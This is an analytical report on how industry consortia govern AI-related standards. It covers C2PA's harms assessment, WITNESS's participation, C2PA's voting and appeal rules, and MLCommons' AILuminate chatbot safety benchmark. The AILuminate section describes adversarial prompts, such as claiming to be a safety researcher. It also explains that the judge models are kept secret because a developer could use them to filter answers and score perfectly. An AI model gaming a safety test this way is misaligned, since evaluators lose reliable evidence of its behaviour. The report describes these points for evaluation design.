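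The critics' best reply is that the public can more easily detect and correct capture in a public body. Mattli and Büthe note that domestic administrative law generally obliges regulators to hear the people a rule affects, disclose their reasons and submit to independent review. Someone who suspects a regulator of weakening a rule can demand its reasons and challenge them in court, while someone with the same suspicion about C2PA depends largely on what its members choose to publish.

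## The case for reform from inside

Some people share the critics' worries about large companies but would rather fix a consortium than hand its decisions to a public authority. They argue that C2PA can protect the public if public-interest groups join early and hold defined powers, such as a say in whether a harmful product keeps its certificate. Their main evidence comes from WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses. WITNESS has worked inside C2PA since 2021, the year the coalition began.

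WITNESS had collaborated since 2012 on tools such as ProofMode, which helps people capture and verify digital evidence, and had contributed to a white paper that helped lay the groundwork for C2PA. In *WITNESS and the C2PA Harms and Misuse Assessment Process*, Gregory (2021) explained that the organisation wanted provenance to be optional and not to rest on people's identities. It also wanted no one to need provenance, by law or in practice, for platforms to show their footage or for viewers to trust it. Otherwise, someone who films police violence might have to choose between attaching a record that could expose them and having their video dismissed.

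Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, drew five lessons from this work: standards bodies should write human rights into their governance, make a place for civil society, assess harms, use non-binding guidance, and oversee what happens after publication. Both work for WITNESS, so this is a participant's account, but parts of it can be checked against C2PA's own documents.

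### Principles and early entry

One of WITNESS's first efforts was to help write C2PA's Guiding Principles, which commit C2PA to reviewing its specifications for threats to human rights and for disproportionate risks to vulnerable groups. The specifications must not require anyone to document their identity, and it must be possible to implement them on older and cheaper phones. Tools must obtain users' informed consent before recording information on their behalf.

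WITNESS found the principles useful in technical debates. When a proposed feature threatened privacy, the charity could cite a commitment that the members had already endorsed, so it did not have to reopen the argument about values each time or rely on engineering arguments alone.

But Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory warn that without enforcement, the protections in the principles may become merely symbolic. Informed consent, for example, is a "must" in the principles, but C2PA's (2024) list of measures against privacy harms includes it only as a recommendation in its guidance.

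WITNESS also pushed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it now co-chairs. The Task Force looks for security weaknesses in the specifications, and WITNESS leads its work on how people might misuse them and what could reduce the harm. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory do not describe any power to hold back a specification that fails the assessment.

They attribute WITNESS's influence to its early arrival, its specialised expertise and having enough money to take part, though less than it needed. C2PA was new, so its first participants could shape its governance. Few established bodies offer that opportunity, and a group joining C2PA today would find the principles already written. The authors therefore want standards bodies to guarantee civil society a role and help pay for it.

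People from other standards bodies have described similar obstacles. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on human rights in the technology industry, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting* (OHCHR and GNI, 2025) reports participants' view that many bodies are open in principle, but that their culture, complexity and demands on staff time disproportionately exclude civil society and small companies. WITNESS's experience is therefore fairly weak evidence that other groups could do the same.

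### Thirty-eight potential harms

The Task Force's largest piece of work is an assessment of how C2PA's standard could hurt people. The Task Force first listed the standard's purposes and everyone it might affect, including people who never use it. It then asked how ordinary use, misuse or abuse could harm each group, and what C2PA could do about those harms. C2PA adapted the method from frameworks by Microsoft and BSR, a sustainable business network.

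The current version lists 38 potential harms in four categories. "Denial of consequential services" includes tools that leave out languages with small markets. "Infringement on human rights" includes an activist who is endangered by accidentally including a location in a video's record. "Erosion of social and democratic structures" covers the risk that viewers will assume any picture without Content Credentials is fake. The last category, physical harm and emotional distress, includes the use of a misleading record to implicate someone in violence.

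C2PA (2024) rated 34 of 38 harms for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. Seven scored "high" on all five criteria. The four unrated harms all concern AI. In one, a government requires certification of AI models to make sure that their training data contains nothing it has censored. The scores are informed judgements from an internal process that drew on experts within C2PA and on WITNESS's earlier research.

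Before version 1.0, the Task Force held feedback sessions with outsiders who worked on human rights, misinformation, activism and digital rights in different parts of the world. WITNESS also ran regional consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. But in its harms document for version 2.0, C2PA still described consultations on that version as something the Task Force was "expected to carry out", even though version 2.0 had already changed who could sign a Content Credential that validators would trust. That change mattered a great deal to small publishers.

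### What happened to one of the harms

One of the seven highest-rated harms is a loss of "journalistic plurality and diversity". The fear is that large media companies will be able to afford C2PA tools while community newspapers and citizen journalists will not, so the public will trust only the large companies. If a local paper then filmed a mayor taking a bribe, the mayor could dismiss the video because it had no Content Credentials.

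In December 2021, C2PA listed three kinds of action against this harm:

- In the specification, small and independent media that could not get a certificate from a recognised issuer could sign with one they had made themselves.
- In the accompanying documents, C2PA was developing guidance on "minimum viable products" to make the standard more accessible.
- Outside the technical work, C2PA should cooperate with others to promote free and accessible tools.

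By June 2024, C2PA had replaced the first action with a note that an implementation had to be on a C2PA trust list to be valid. The guidance was still "being developed" two and a half years later, and the promise of cooperation was unchanged. C2PA acknowledged that the new rule "may add barriers to smaller organizations or individuals" who want to sign their own records.

This harm led to binding text, but that text made the harm worse. C2PA removed the specification's only concrete protection and left small publishers with unfinished guidance and an aspiration.

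The change had a decent security rationale, so commercial pressure is not the only possible explanation. Anyone can make their own certificate in any name, so a self-made certificate proves little about who signed a picture. In the same 2024 table, C2PA lists the trust list as a defence against misleading records, another of the 38 harms. The table does not record who weighed the risk of forgery against access for small publishers, or whether the Task Force agreed with the choice.

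C2PA did more to address the assessment's privacy harms. As of version 2.0, what C2PA calls "controlled assertions" cannot include explicit personal information, and C2PA cites this rule as a response to several of those harms. Not everyone liked the rule, and World Privacy Forum reports that some users of the framework want creators' identities to stay attached to their work. It is hard to tell how much credit WITNESS deserves, because Gregory wrote in 2021 that other members had also championed protections. The rule also still permits the companion specification on identity. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes a hypothetical case from WITNESS's 2026 privacy report in which editing software adds a user's account details by default.

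Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory thought in 2025 that it was too early to tell whether C2PA would give real priority to the Task Force's recommendations when they conflicted with commercial pressures or implementers' preferences. The two cases above do not settle this, because the privacy rule probably put little burden on most implementers, and security concerns as well as commercial ones can explain the trust list.

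### Guidance, and oversight after publication

Many of the actions against the 38 harms are in non-binding documents. C2PA's user experience guidance, for example, recommends ways to give creators control over their personal information. C2PA accepts that the specification may not be able to address every harm, and that implementers will have to deal with some of them based on their own users and circumstances.

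Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory think such documents are worth the effort. WITNESS was heavily involved in early versions of the Explainer, which describes the standard to the general public. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory credit the Explainer with helping people outside the industry to comment. But no one checks whether implementers follow the guidance. They also see a risk that companies will use it to suggest they have dealt with human rights concerns when they have changed nothing. The engineers who build the tools may not read it. A security review on Shostack + Friends Blog called the relationship between C2PA's documents "complex" and noted that the specification's section on harms points to yet another document.

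The fifth lesson is that rights protections succeed or fail after a standard is published. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, deliberately does not police their use. C2PA, by contrast, set up a conformance programme after version 2.0 to check products. WITNESS saw a chance to also ask for an independent body to handle products that meet every technical requirement but break the law or violate human rights. A hypothetical example is a camera app that produces flawless Content Credentials but secretly sends the police the names of people who film protests.

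WITNESS sets four conditions for the body it proposes. The body's findings must feed into the conformance programme and be able to trigger action. It must be independent of implementers, certificate issuers and C2PA itself. Its members should come from different regions and backgrounds, and it should work under a public charter that allows for review and appeal. It could recommend penalties, including revoking certificates.

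This is the closest WITNESS has come to asking for a defined power. It is probably also the hardest request for C2PA's members to accept, because outsiders could put a company's certificate at risk. The body would be weak if it could only recommend penalties, because someone else could refuse to impose them. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory also suggest that standards bodies provide resources for such oversight, which could make it financially dependent on the organisation it is meant to be independent of. The proposal was still conceptual in 2025. WITNESS wrote in *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), an account of a meeting in Geneva that July, that the governance mechanisms needed "do not fully exist yet".

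### Legitimacy without power

Critics of this approach can argue that WITNESS makes C2PA look accountable while the companies keep control of the decisions. In a small example from September 2021, Adrian Gropper was worried that the technology could harm individuals, and someone writing on C2PA's behalf answered him on a W3C mailing list by pointing to the draft specification's section on harms. The writer also asked for ideas about how to reduce such harm. But the reply used the existence of a harms assessment to defend C2PA before anyone could know whether the assessment would change much.

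The July 2025 workshop is a stronger example. OHCHR and GNI report that participants "heralded" C2PA as a human rights-based approach to standard-setting because civil society members had created the Task Force. They were praising C2PA for having the Task Force, without naming anything it had achieved. One speaker at the same workshop warned that formal equality often masks differences in power and expertise.

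WITNESS has also publicly supported the standard. According to its *Our Work on AI*, WITNESS told the European Commission in 2025 that C2PA's specifications were a potential way to meet the AI Act's transparency duties. Such a recommendation presumably carries more weight from a human rights group than from Adobe.

But WITNESS's participation has also produced material for C2PA's opponents. World Privacy Forum, which is independent of C2PA, used the harms document to support its warnings about privacy and civil liberties. It could quote C2PA's acknowledgement that use of the tools "may result in human rights violations". C2PA might never have published such a frank list of its standard's dangers if no human rights group had taken part.

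WITNESS has also remained outspoken as a member. In October 2026 it joined Digital Medusa in urging the Commission to reject the use of C2PA for copyright management, saying this use could endanger creators' privacy, anonymity and safety. Two months earlier, WITNESS had supported a California transparency bill and asked for an amendment to keep provenance disclosures linked to content after cropping or resizing, where technically feasible. It can ask legislators for measures it cannot get from C2PA. It could also resign, as the digital rights group Access Now did from the Partnership on AI, though the threat is useful only if C2PA values its membership.

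This is a good answer to the charge that WITNESS is merely decorative, but it is less convincing about how much power WITNESS has. WITNESS can propose changes, put dangers on the record and complain in public, but Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory do not name a feature that the largest members wanted and WITNESS stopped. They did not set out to list C2PA's successes and failures. Still, the reformers' case depends on public-interest groups having defined powers, and WITNESS has mostly had influence instead.

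### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement between supporters of industry consortia, critics who fear capture and reformers comes down largely to five questions of fact:

- What do C2PA's votes allow? If a few large members can block a text, WITNESS has to persuade them, however early it joined. If they cannot, the critics' theory of control loses much of its force.
- Does money change outcomes? If it does, reformers need to know whether cheaper seats would help, or whether groups like WITNESS also need votes.
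- Have comparable bodies ever refused their incumbents? A clear case of a consortium imposing a costly rule on its largest members would show that it can happen, and that body's procedures would give reformers something to copy.
- Does the C2PA standard contain duties that cost its members much? Binding duties on the companies that run generators and platforms would count against the critics.
- Do the members follow the standard? If they sign up and then strip or hide the records, the public gets neither strict rules nor wide use, and reformers have a stronger argument for independent oversight.

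## Who can vote in C2PA, and how few can block

C2PA's Steering Committee has eleven members, and any three of them can stop a new version of the Content Credentials specification. This follows from the membership agreement that every C2PA member signs. The Joint Development Foundation's current version of the agreement dates from October 2025. An earlier version had a lower fee for the top membership level, broader rights of appeal and a different test of who counts as a voter.

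### Three levels of membership

The rights and fees in the table come from the October 2025 agreement, and the routes of entry come from introductory slides that C2PA used in mid-2025. The headcounts come from C2PA's member list of November 2026.

| | Steering | General | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to join | By invitation | By application | Open to all |
| Annual fee | $35,000 | $5,000 | None |
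| Linux Foundation membership | Required, at extra cost | Required, at extra cost | Not required |
| Working groups | Any | Any | Those the Steering Committee designates |
| Vote in a working group if consensus fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place on the Steering Committee | Yes | No | No |
| Members | 11 | 37 | About 450 |

A Contributor can submit text to a working group and object to text from others. If it keeps objecting and the group cannot agree, it can force a vote, but it cannot take part in that vote. Most of the news organisations in C2PA are Contributors, including the New York Times, Agence France-Presse and France Télévisions, and so is the Partnership on AI. WITNESS and the Associated Press are General Members and can vote.

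The Steering Committee approves specifications, admits new members, decides which working groups exist and what they may work on, and can adopt policies that bind everyone. It can also replace the charter with a newer version from the Joint Development Foundation, which takes effect 30 days later. General Members have no vote on replacing the charter, so they had no formal say in the October 2025 changes.

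### Invitation and price

The slides from mid-2025 listed the Steering fee as $27,000, so the price of a seat rose by about 30% within months. The General fee stayed at $5,000.

If all members paid the full rate, the Steering Members would bring in $385,000 a year and the General Members $185,000, a total of $570,000. The Linux Foundation, which holds the money, would keep 9% of that, or $51,300, for administration. The real total is probably lower. The slides include a cheaper tier for non-profits (the October 2025 fee schedule does not), and when the fee rose, existing members may have kept paying the old rate until they renewed.

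The Steering Members would provide about two-thirds of this income, but no single one would provide more than about 6%. The largest members' leverage probably comes more from their products than from their fees. C2PA could survive losing Google's $35,000, but it would have much more trouble replacing Google's phones, search engine and video platform.

The fee also does little to explain who has a seat. Samsung, Huawei, Qualcomm, Canon and Bloomberg are all General Members, and all of them could easily afford another $30,000 a year. Either they do not want a seat or C2PA has not offered them one. Truepic, a far smaller company, has had a seat since C2PA began.

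A charity that raised $35,000 would still need an invitation to join the committee. The agreement sets no criteria for issuing one and reserves no seats for particular interests. Under the agreement, "any party with a direct and material interest" may participate, but free membership as a Contributor would satisfy that term. Since the committee must approve new members by its usual procedure, three of the existing eleven could keep the charity out.

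A rich company cannot buy several seats, because a member and all the companies it controls share one vote. Google and YouTube, for example, cannot vote separately. Any company, regardless of budget, needs two allies to block a specification.

Price matters more at the lower membership tiers. To vote as well as speak, a small newsroom must pay $5,000 a year plus the cost of Linux Foundation membership, and it needs staff time to follow technical meetings.

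The Joint Development Foundation's standard agreement includes an option for the committee's existing participants to choose new ones from any level of membership, including Contributors, if the Steering Members give up their right to appoint their own. In the foundation's earlier agreement, C2PA chose the other option, under which each Steering Member appoints one person. Reformers who want a seat for a human rights group could therefore ask C2PA to switch, but the committee would have to agree, and it would still choose the group.

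### From draft to specification

Suppose a General Member wants to require validators to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, a check that is currently optional. The member would take the proposal to the Technical Working Group, which writes the specification. The group can work only within the scope of its charter, which includes establishing "a trust framework", so a rule about certificates should qualify.

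A duty on platforms to display Content Credentials would fit the group's scope less obviously, because the scope covers what records contain and how tools store, secure and recover them, but does not mention display. If the group's chair thought the proposal fell outside the scope, the Steering Committee would have to change the charter before work could start.

The revocation rule would then need three approvals. First, the working group adopts the text as a draft, which becomes the basis for all later work. Under the earlier agreement, any participant, including a Contributor, could submit an initial document before this step. The 2025 agreement omits that submission step, although members at every level can still contribute text.

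Second, when the group thinks the draft is finished, its chair presents it for the group's approval. Third, at least 30 days later, C2PA's chair presents it to the Steering Committee. The wait, which is also new, gives members time to exclude patents. The agreement sets no maximum wait, so nothing in it would stop a chair from delaying an approved draft indefinitely. Spelling corrections and changes to explanatory text can skip the wait.

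Steering Members may join any working group, so they take part at every stage. An engineer from a platform can warn the group that a clause will fail in the committee, and the group may drop the clause without anyone on the committee having to reject it.

At each of the three stages, the members first look for consensus. The agreement uses the usual test, "the absence of sustained opposition", and the chair of the body concerned decides whether a proposal has met it. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "sustained", so a chair could treat one company's refusal to give way as the end of consensus, or could note the objection and move on. It also doesn't prevent a chair from taking an objection more seriously when it comes from Microsoft than from a two-person start-up.

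Employees of Steering Members make these judgements. ICM Conference's speaker biography, *Leonard Rosenthol*, describes him as a senior scientist at Adobe and chair of the Technical Working Group. Adobe's *Building Trust with Customers in the Age of AI* (2026) lists chairing that group as part of the company's role.

Google and Sony appear to share the C2PA chair. C2PA (2026) named Clement Wolf as its chair in July, and *Clement Wolf*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists him as a director at Google Trust & Safety. Three months earlier, the news industry body IPTC had described Dan Dzuban of Sony as the Steering Committee's current chair. Sony calls itself co-chair as of December 2026 in *Camera Authenticity Solution*. A Google employee has also co-chaired the task force on product conformance, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reflecting on the 2025 Content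 Authenticity Summit at Cornell Tech*.

Each of these people may have to decide whether their own employer's objection counts as sustained opposition, though there is no public evidence that any of them has misjudged consensus.

### Counting the votes

If consensus fails, a proposal needs yes votes from at least 75% of all active voting members, not just of those who cast a ballot. Electronic ballots stay open for at least seven days and offer only "yes" and "no". Members have no option to abstain, and not voting has the same effect as voting no.

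With *n* active members, a proposal needs 0.75*n* yes votes, rounded up. The number that can block it is *n*/4, rounded down, plus one. The table assumes that everyone in each body is active.

| Body | Active members | Yes votes needed | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee, six founders | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Steering Committee, November 2026 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Steering Committee with one more member | 12 | 9 | 4 |
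| Working group, 11 Steering and 15 General Members | 26 | 20 | 7 |
| Working group, all Steering and General Members | 48 | 36 | 13 |

On the present committee, eight votes out of eleven come to 73%, just short of the threshold. Approval became harder when TikTok joined as the eleventh member in July 2026, because the number of yes votes needed rose from eight to nine while three members could still block. A twelfth member would make approval easier, since nine votes would still be enough and blocking would take four. So if C2PA gave a seat to a human rights group, every existing member's power to block would weaken slightly, however the group voted.

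Votes in a working group are much less favourable to the Steering Members on paper. If all 48 eligible members took part, 36 of the 37 General Members could approve a draft with every Steering Member opposed. The eleven Steering Members would need the votes of two General Members to stop it. They could block it alone only if the group had 43 or fewer active members. It probably does, because a working group counts only the members that have joined and remain active, and many General Members have no obvious reason to follow every technical meeting.

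Even if every General Member voted for a draft, the Steering Committee could still reject it, because General Members have no votes there. But thirteen General Members could block a draft that all eleven Steering Members wanted, because a draft has to pass the working group before it reaches the committee.

The voting rule can preserve protections as well as block them. Removing a duty from the specification requires the same approvals as adding one, so three committee members could keep an existing privacy rule even if the other eight wanted to remove it. The supermajority requirement therefore favours the existing text, which helps the public only if that text is good.

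### Who counts as active

The October 2025 agreement also changed who counts in the 75%. Under the earlier version, a member had to have taken part in at least two of the last four meetings. Now a member counts if, in the past three months, it has taken part in one meeting, electronic vote or consensus decision, or has proposed a contribution. If a body has been inactive for six months, or is less than six months old, all its Steering and General Members count.

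This could matter a good deal in a large working group. Suppose 20 voting members attend regularly and another 16 have attended once during the quarter. A proposal needed 15 votes out of 20 under the old rule and needs 27 out of 36 under the new one, so it would fail if all 20 regulars supported it but the other 16 didn't vote.

However, the new rule makes it easier for small organisations to keep their vote. A charity with only one employee working on the subject might miss three meetings out of four. Before 2025 it would have lost its vote, but now it keeps it by attending once a quarter. The change therefore makes it easier for such a group to help block a proposal, though it also makes it harder for the group to get its own proposals passed.

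It is hard to say whether anyone at C2PA intended this. The wording may well have come from the Joint Development Foundation's standard text, since the old agreement follows version 5.0.1 of that text and the new one follows version 6.0.

### The eleven seats by business interest

The Steering Members do not all want the same thing from a provenance standard. Grouped by the parts of their business that a strict rule would affect most, with some companies in more than one group, they look like this:

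- **AI generators:** Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offer tools that make images or video, and would have to attach whatever records the standard required.
- **Platforms:** Google, Meta and TikTok run some of the largest services on which people see pictures and video, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. They would bear most of the cost of preserving and displaying records.
- **Cameras and verification:** Sony makes cameras, and Truepic sells tools for verifying photographs.
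- **Media and advertising:** The BBC is the only news organisation on the committee, and Publicis is an advertising group.

Three votes are enough to block a rule. The companies with generators have six and the platforms have four, while the BBC and Publicis together have two. The committee has no human rights group, consumer organisation or university. The BBC, a public broadcaster, comes closest to a public-interest member, but it has its own interests as a publisher.

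The six companies with generators make up 55% of the Steering Committee. That exceeds both of the American National Standards Institute's traditional limits for one interest category, a third for safety-related standards and half for others. C2PA promises "balance" in its charter but sets no number, so this breaks none of its rules. The generator companies' share is considerably smaller among the 48 members that can vote in working groups, which include camera makers, chip designers, certificate issuers and music companies.

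A group that could block a rule may not want to. Sony charges photographers $24.99 a year for a licence to sign their pictures, and up to $19.99 a month for a service that issues verification reports. Truepic's business depends on people caring where a photograph came from. Adobe has put Content Credentials into its own products and might welcome a rule that forced rivals to do the same. All three could plausibly gain from a stricter standard, and by joining the platforms' opponents they could also block a weaker one.

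The platforms compete with one another, but their interests are more alike, at least on a duty to display records, which would place the same kind of burden on each of them. If the critics' theory of capture is right, a proposal for such a duty ought to fail, and the platforms could defeat it on their own.

### Arrivals and departures

The committee's membership has shifted towards AI developers and platforms. When Sony joined in March 2022, the other seats belonged to the six founders and Twitter (Sony, 2022). Two of the founders, Arm and Intel, are chip companies. Publicis joined in June 2023. The five later members, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and TikTok, joined between February 2024 and July 2026, according to C2PA.

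Over the same period, both chip companies and Twitter lost or gave up their seats. A September press release by C2PA (2024) still listed Intel as a committee member but not Arm. By November 2026, Arm was a General Member and X (formerly Twitter) was a Contributor. Intel, which helped found C2PA, was also a Contributor, with no vote.

C2PA's news page has an announcement for every company that joined the committee after its founding, but none for the three departures. The companies that left may have lost interest or decided that the seat was not worth the money. The committee can also demote a member to the General level. Demotion alone would not explain why Intel and X are now on the free level, but the public record does not rule out any of these explanations.

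Supporters of consortia can count it as a success that the companies that generate and distribute most synthetic media are now in C2PA, but recruiting them also gave them enough votes to block rules. In March 2022, perhaps two of the committee's eight members ran large social platforms (Twitter and Microsoft), one short of the three needed to block a rule. By November 2026, the committee had four such members.

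### Appeals and expulsion

Someone who loses a decision in C2PA has few ways to challenge it. The earlier agreement allowed appeals on any ground. The chair and the Steering Committee had to consider appeals against the committee's decisions in good faith. Appeals against a working group's decision went to that group's own chair. In both cases the chair had to reply in writing within a "reasonable time".

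Since October 2025, members can appeal only against procedural errors, such as a vote held without proper notice. They have 30 days to complain and should normally get an answer within 90 days. A member that thinks a specification endangers journalists cannot appeal on that ground if the working group followed the rules.

This narrowing has a parallel in the US government's criteria for fair standards bodies, which also treat appeals as a check on procedure. For working groups, the new rule is an improvement in one respect, because appeals now go to the Steering Committee and the chair who made a disputed decision no longer reviews it. Any participant, even a Contributor, can appeal this way.

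The appeal procedure for the Steering Committee's own decisions is weaker. Only Steering Members can appeal, and C2PA's chair resolves the appeal alone, even when the complaint is that the chair wrongly declared consensus. The agreement requires the chair to be impartial but does not provide for anyone else to decide the appeal instead.

With a 75% vote, the Steering Committee can also demote a Steering Member to General Member at the end of its term, expel any member from C2PA or remove any member from a working group. The member in question does not vote. If that member is on the committee, at least eight of the other ten have to agree, so three allies are enough to protect it. A General Member such as WITNESS has no vote on the committee, and nine of the eleven committee members could expel it.

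The agreement does not require the committee to give a reason, and a General Member cannot appeal the decision. There is no sign that C2PA has used this power against a critic. WITNESS has publicly opposed one use of the standard and was still on the member list in November 2026. But the power could make a smaller organisation more careful about what it says, particularly if its work depends on access to the drafts.

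### Votes that outsiders cannot see

C2PA does not appear to publish minutes or vote counts, so it is unclear whether any votes are contested. A published specification shows only that either the chair found consensus or at least three-quarters of the active committee members voted yes. The public also cannot tell how many General Members are active in the Technical Working Group, whether the committee has rejected a finished draft, or whom it has declined to invite.

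C2PA removed personal identity from its core specification in version 2.0, a change the World Privacy Forum dates to January 2024. According to the Forum, C2PA's drafters called it a "philosophical change" and a "significant departure". Some news publishers are still unhappy with it. At IPTC's summit in Toronto in April 2026, Bruce MacCormack, speaking for a coalition of music, entertainment, advertising and news organisations, said that "C2PA alone is insufficient" without a separate identity specification.

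If C2PA ever held a contested vote, it could plausibly have been on this change. The World Privacy Forum interviewed people who had worked closely with the standard, but it does not report a vote. The BBC was the only news organisation on the committee. Its view of the change is not public, and it could not have blocked the change alone.

The secrecy is partly contractual. Under the agreement, what members disclose in C2PA's work is not confidential, but they may not make any of it public without the approval of the working group or the Steering Committee, unless C2PA has already done so. Outsiders who help with a draft sign a similar promise, which expired after five years under the earlier agreement but has no expiry date in the 2025 version.

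There are ordinary reasons for such a rule. Engineers may be more willing to suggest half-formed ideas in private, and companies may reveal product plans that a draft depends on. But the rule also stops members from releasing, on their own, the evidence critics would need to prove capture, such as a weakened draft and the name of whoever objected to it. If three Steering Members blocked a protective rule, a fourth that wanted to tell the public would need the committee's approval, and the same three could withhold that approval.

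## Who can vote in MLCommons and the Partnership on AI

A charity can buy a vote in C2PA's working groups for $5,000 a year plus the cost of Linux Foundation membership. In MLCommons, the consortium behind Croissant, a charity can buy only a limited vote, meant for organisations interested only in automotive benchmarks. The Partnership on AI reserves half of its board for non-profits, but its recommendations are voluntary.

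### Fees and votes in MLCommons

The table shows the main levels on the membership page of MLCommons as it stood in October 2025.

| Level | Open to | Annual fee | One-off joining fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, large | Companies with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| General, small | Companies with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| General, academic | University faculty | None | None | Yes |
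| Automotive sponsor | Organisations interested only in automotive benchmarks | $18,000 | $18,000 | Limited |
| Observer, large | Non-profits and government bodies with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | No |
| Observer, small | Non-profits and government bodies with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | No |
| Observer, very small or individual | Organisations with fewer than 10 employees, and individuals | None | None | No |

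A chip maker and a hospital charity with 600 employees each would both pay $180,000 in their first year, but only the chip maker could vote. This distinction seems fairly new. MLCommons' *Join Our Community*, an earlier version of the page, sorted paying members only by number of employees and offered all of them voting rights. The fees were also lower, at $75,000 and $15,000. The later page doesn't explain why non-profits don't get a full vote.

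University faculty are the main voters from outside industry. They apply as individuals, pay nothing and get full academic benefits after six months.

A large company pays about five times as much for its first year in MLCommons as for a year on C2PA's Steering Committee, but gets less control. MLCommons gives it a vote in an organisation with more than 125 members, while a C2PA Steering Member holds one of eleven seats and can block a specification with just two allies.

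### What the members vote on

MLCommons' members elect its directors and the chairs of its working groups. The executive director announced the results for 2024 to 2026 in *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members* (Kanter, 2024). Members re-elected four directors, who were one class of a larger board: an Nvidia employee and an Intel employee to general seats, the founder of Myrtle.ai to a seat for small organisations, and a Harvard professor to an academic seat.

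Chip makers have long been prominent on MLCommons' board. MLCommons (2021) announced three new directors, two of them from Graphcore and Qualcomm. Chip makers probably have more at stake in MLCommons' speed benchmarks, which compare their products, than in a test of chatbots.

The elections for chairs matter more for the content of a standard. Of the 19 people elected to chair working groups in 2024, 12 worked for companies, including three from Google. One of the three, Peter Mattson, chaired the AI safety group. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes Mattson as the founder and president of MLCommons. Four of the other chairs, including the chair of the datasets group, took part as individuals.

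Non-members can join 11 of MLCommons' 18 working groups, including those for Croissant and for AI risk and reliability. The other seven, which mostly run speed benchmarks and the software behind them, admit only members and affiliates. Any person or organisation can be an affiliate, but affiliates take part silently. Companies on US trade restriction lists can become members but may work only on open initiatives.

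An outsider may therefore have more influence in MLCommons than the fee table suggests. The AI risk and reliability group settles design questions by consensus, so a charity could argue about which harms to test for without joining or paying, but it would have no say in who chairs the group or directs MLCommons.

### A safety test written partly by the companies it grades

This arrangement produced AILuminate, a benchmark from the risk and reliability group that measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer when someone tries to get one. It does not deal with provenance, but it is a useful comparison because a strict test could embarrass some of the companies that helped write it.

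MLCommons released version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singaporean government agency. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists about a hundred authors. The 22 main ones include employees of Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind, Sony AI and Qualcomm, alongside academics, consultants and MLCommons staff. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology. According to the paper, the group was open to everyone but consisted mainly of researchers and engineers. The participating organisations listed in MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but hardly any consumer or human rights groups.

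The test covers 12 hazards in three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections, which are acceptable in some products but not in others.

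For specialised advice, the test checks only for a disclaimer, so a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice passes if it also tells the user to see a doctor. This rule makes grading easier, and developers can meet it with little effort.

MLCommons hired three suppliers to write most of the prompts. The English test has 24,000 prompts, split equally between a practice set and a secret official set, with 1,000 per hazard in each. Half are written as if by a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and the rest as if by someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Several AI models together judge the chatbot's answers, and people check a small sample.

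MLCommons considered safety models from Meta and Google, among others, for this jury. It used several judges partly because a single judge might favour its own developer's products. It keeps the final selection secret because a developer with access to the judges could use them to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the jury is fair.

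### How the grades work

A system's score, *S*, is the percentage of its answers that the judges find unacceptable. MLCommons divides this by a reference system's score to get a ratio, *S\**. To set the reference score, it takes the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores.

A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good". A ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair", and 3 or more earns "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, an *S* of no more than 0.1%.

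Suppose the reference system gives 240 unacceptable answers to the 12,000 official prompts. A chatbot that gives 300 has a ratio of 1.25 and is rated "Good". It would need 120 or fewer for "Very Good" and 12 or fewer for "Excellent". If better small models then cut the reference figure to 120, the same chatbot would have a ratio of 2.5 and drop to "Fair".

The scale can therefore become stricter without anyone voting for a stricter rule, which is an advantage in a consortium of incumbents. But it grades companies mostly against the industry's current state. If every chatbot handled questions about suicide badly, most of them could still be rated "Good". The grades for individual hazards use the same method, so they would not reveal the problem either.

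### Whose grades MLCommons publishes

MLCommons' first results covered the four developers it considered of greatest public interest: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It added Mistral for a planned French version, and tested OLMo, an older model from a non-profit, to show how difficult the benchmark was. It also offered the project's corporate sponsors the option to be included. This is probably how two Microsoft models got onto the list, since none of the other reasons applies to them.

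MLCommons included the four main developers based on public interest, not sponsorship. These developers had some influence over what it tested. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it worked with each of them to pick one advanced model and one cheaper or more accessible model. A sponsor outside this group could avoid a public grade by not opting in.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives grades for 15 systems, all now long superseded:

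| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Two Claude models from Anthropic, Google's small Gemma 2, one Microsoft model |
| Good | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models each from OpenAI and Meta, one from Microsoft, two from Mistral with an added filter |
| Fair | The same two Mistral models without the filter |
| Poor | OLMo |

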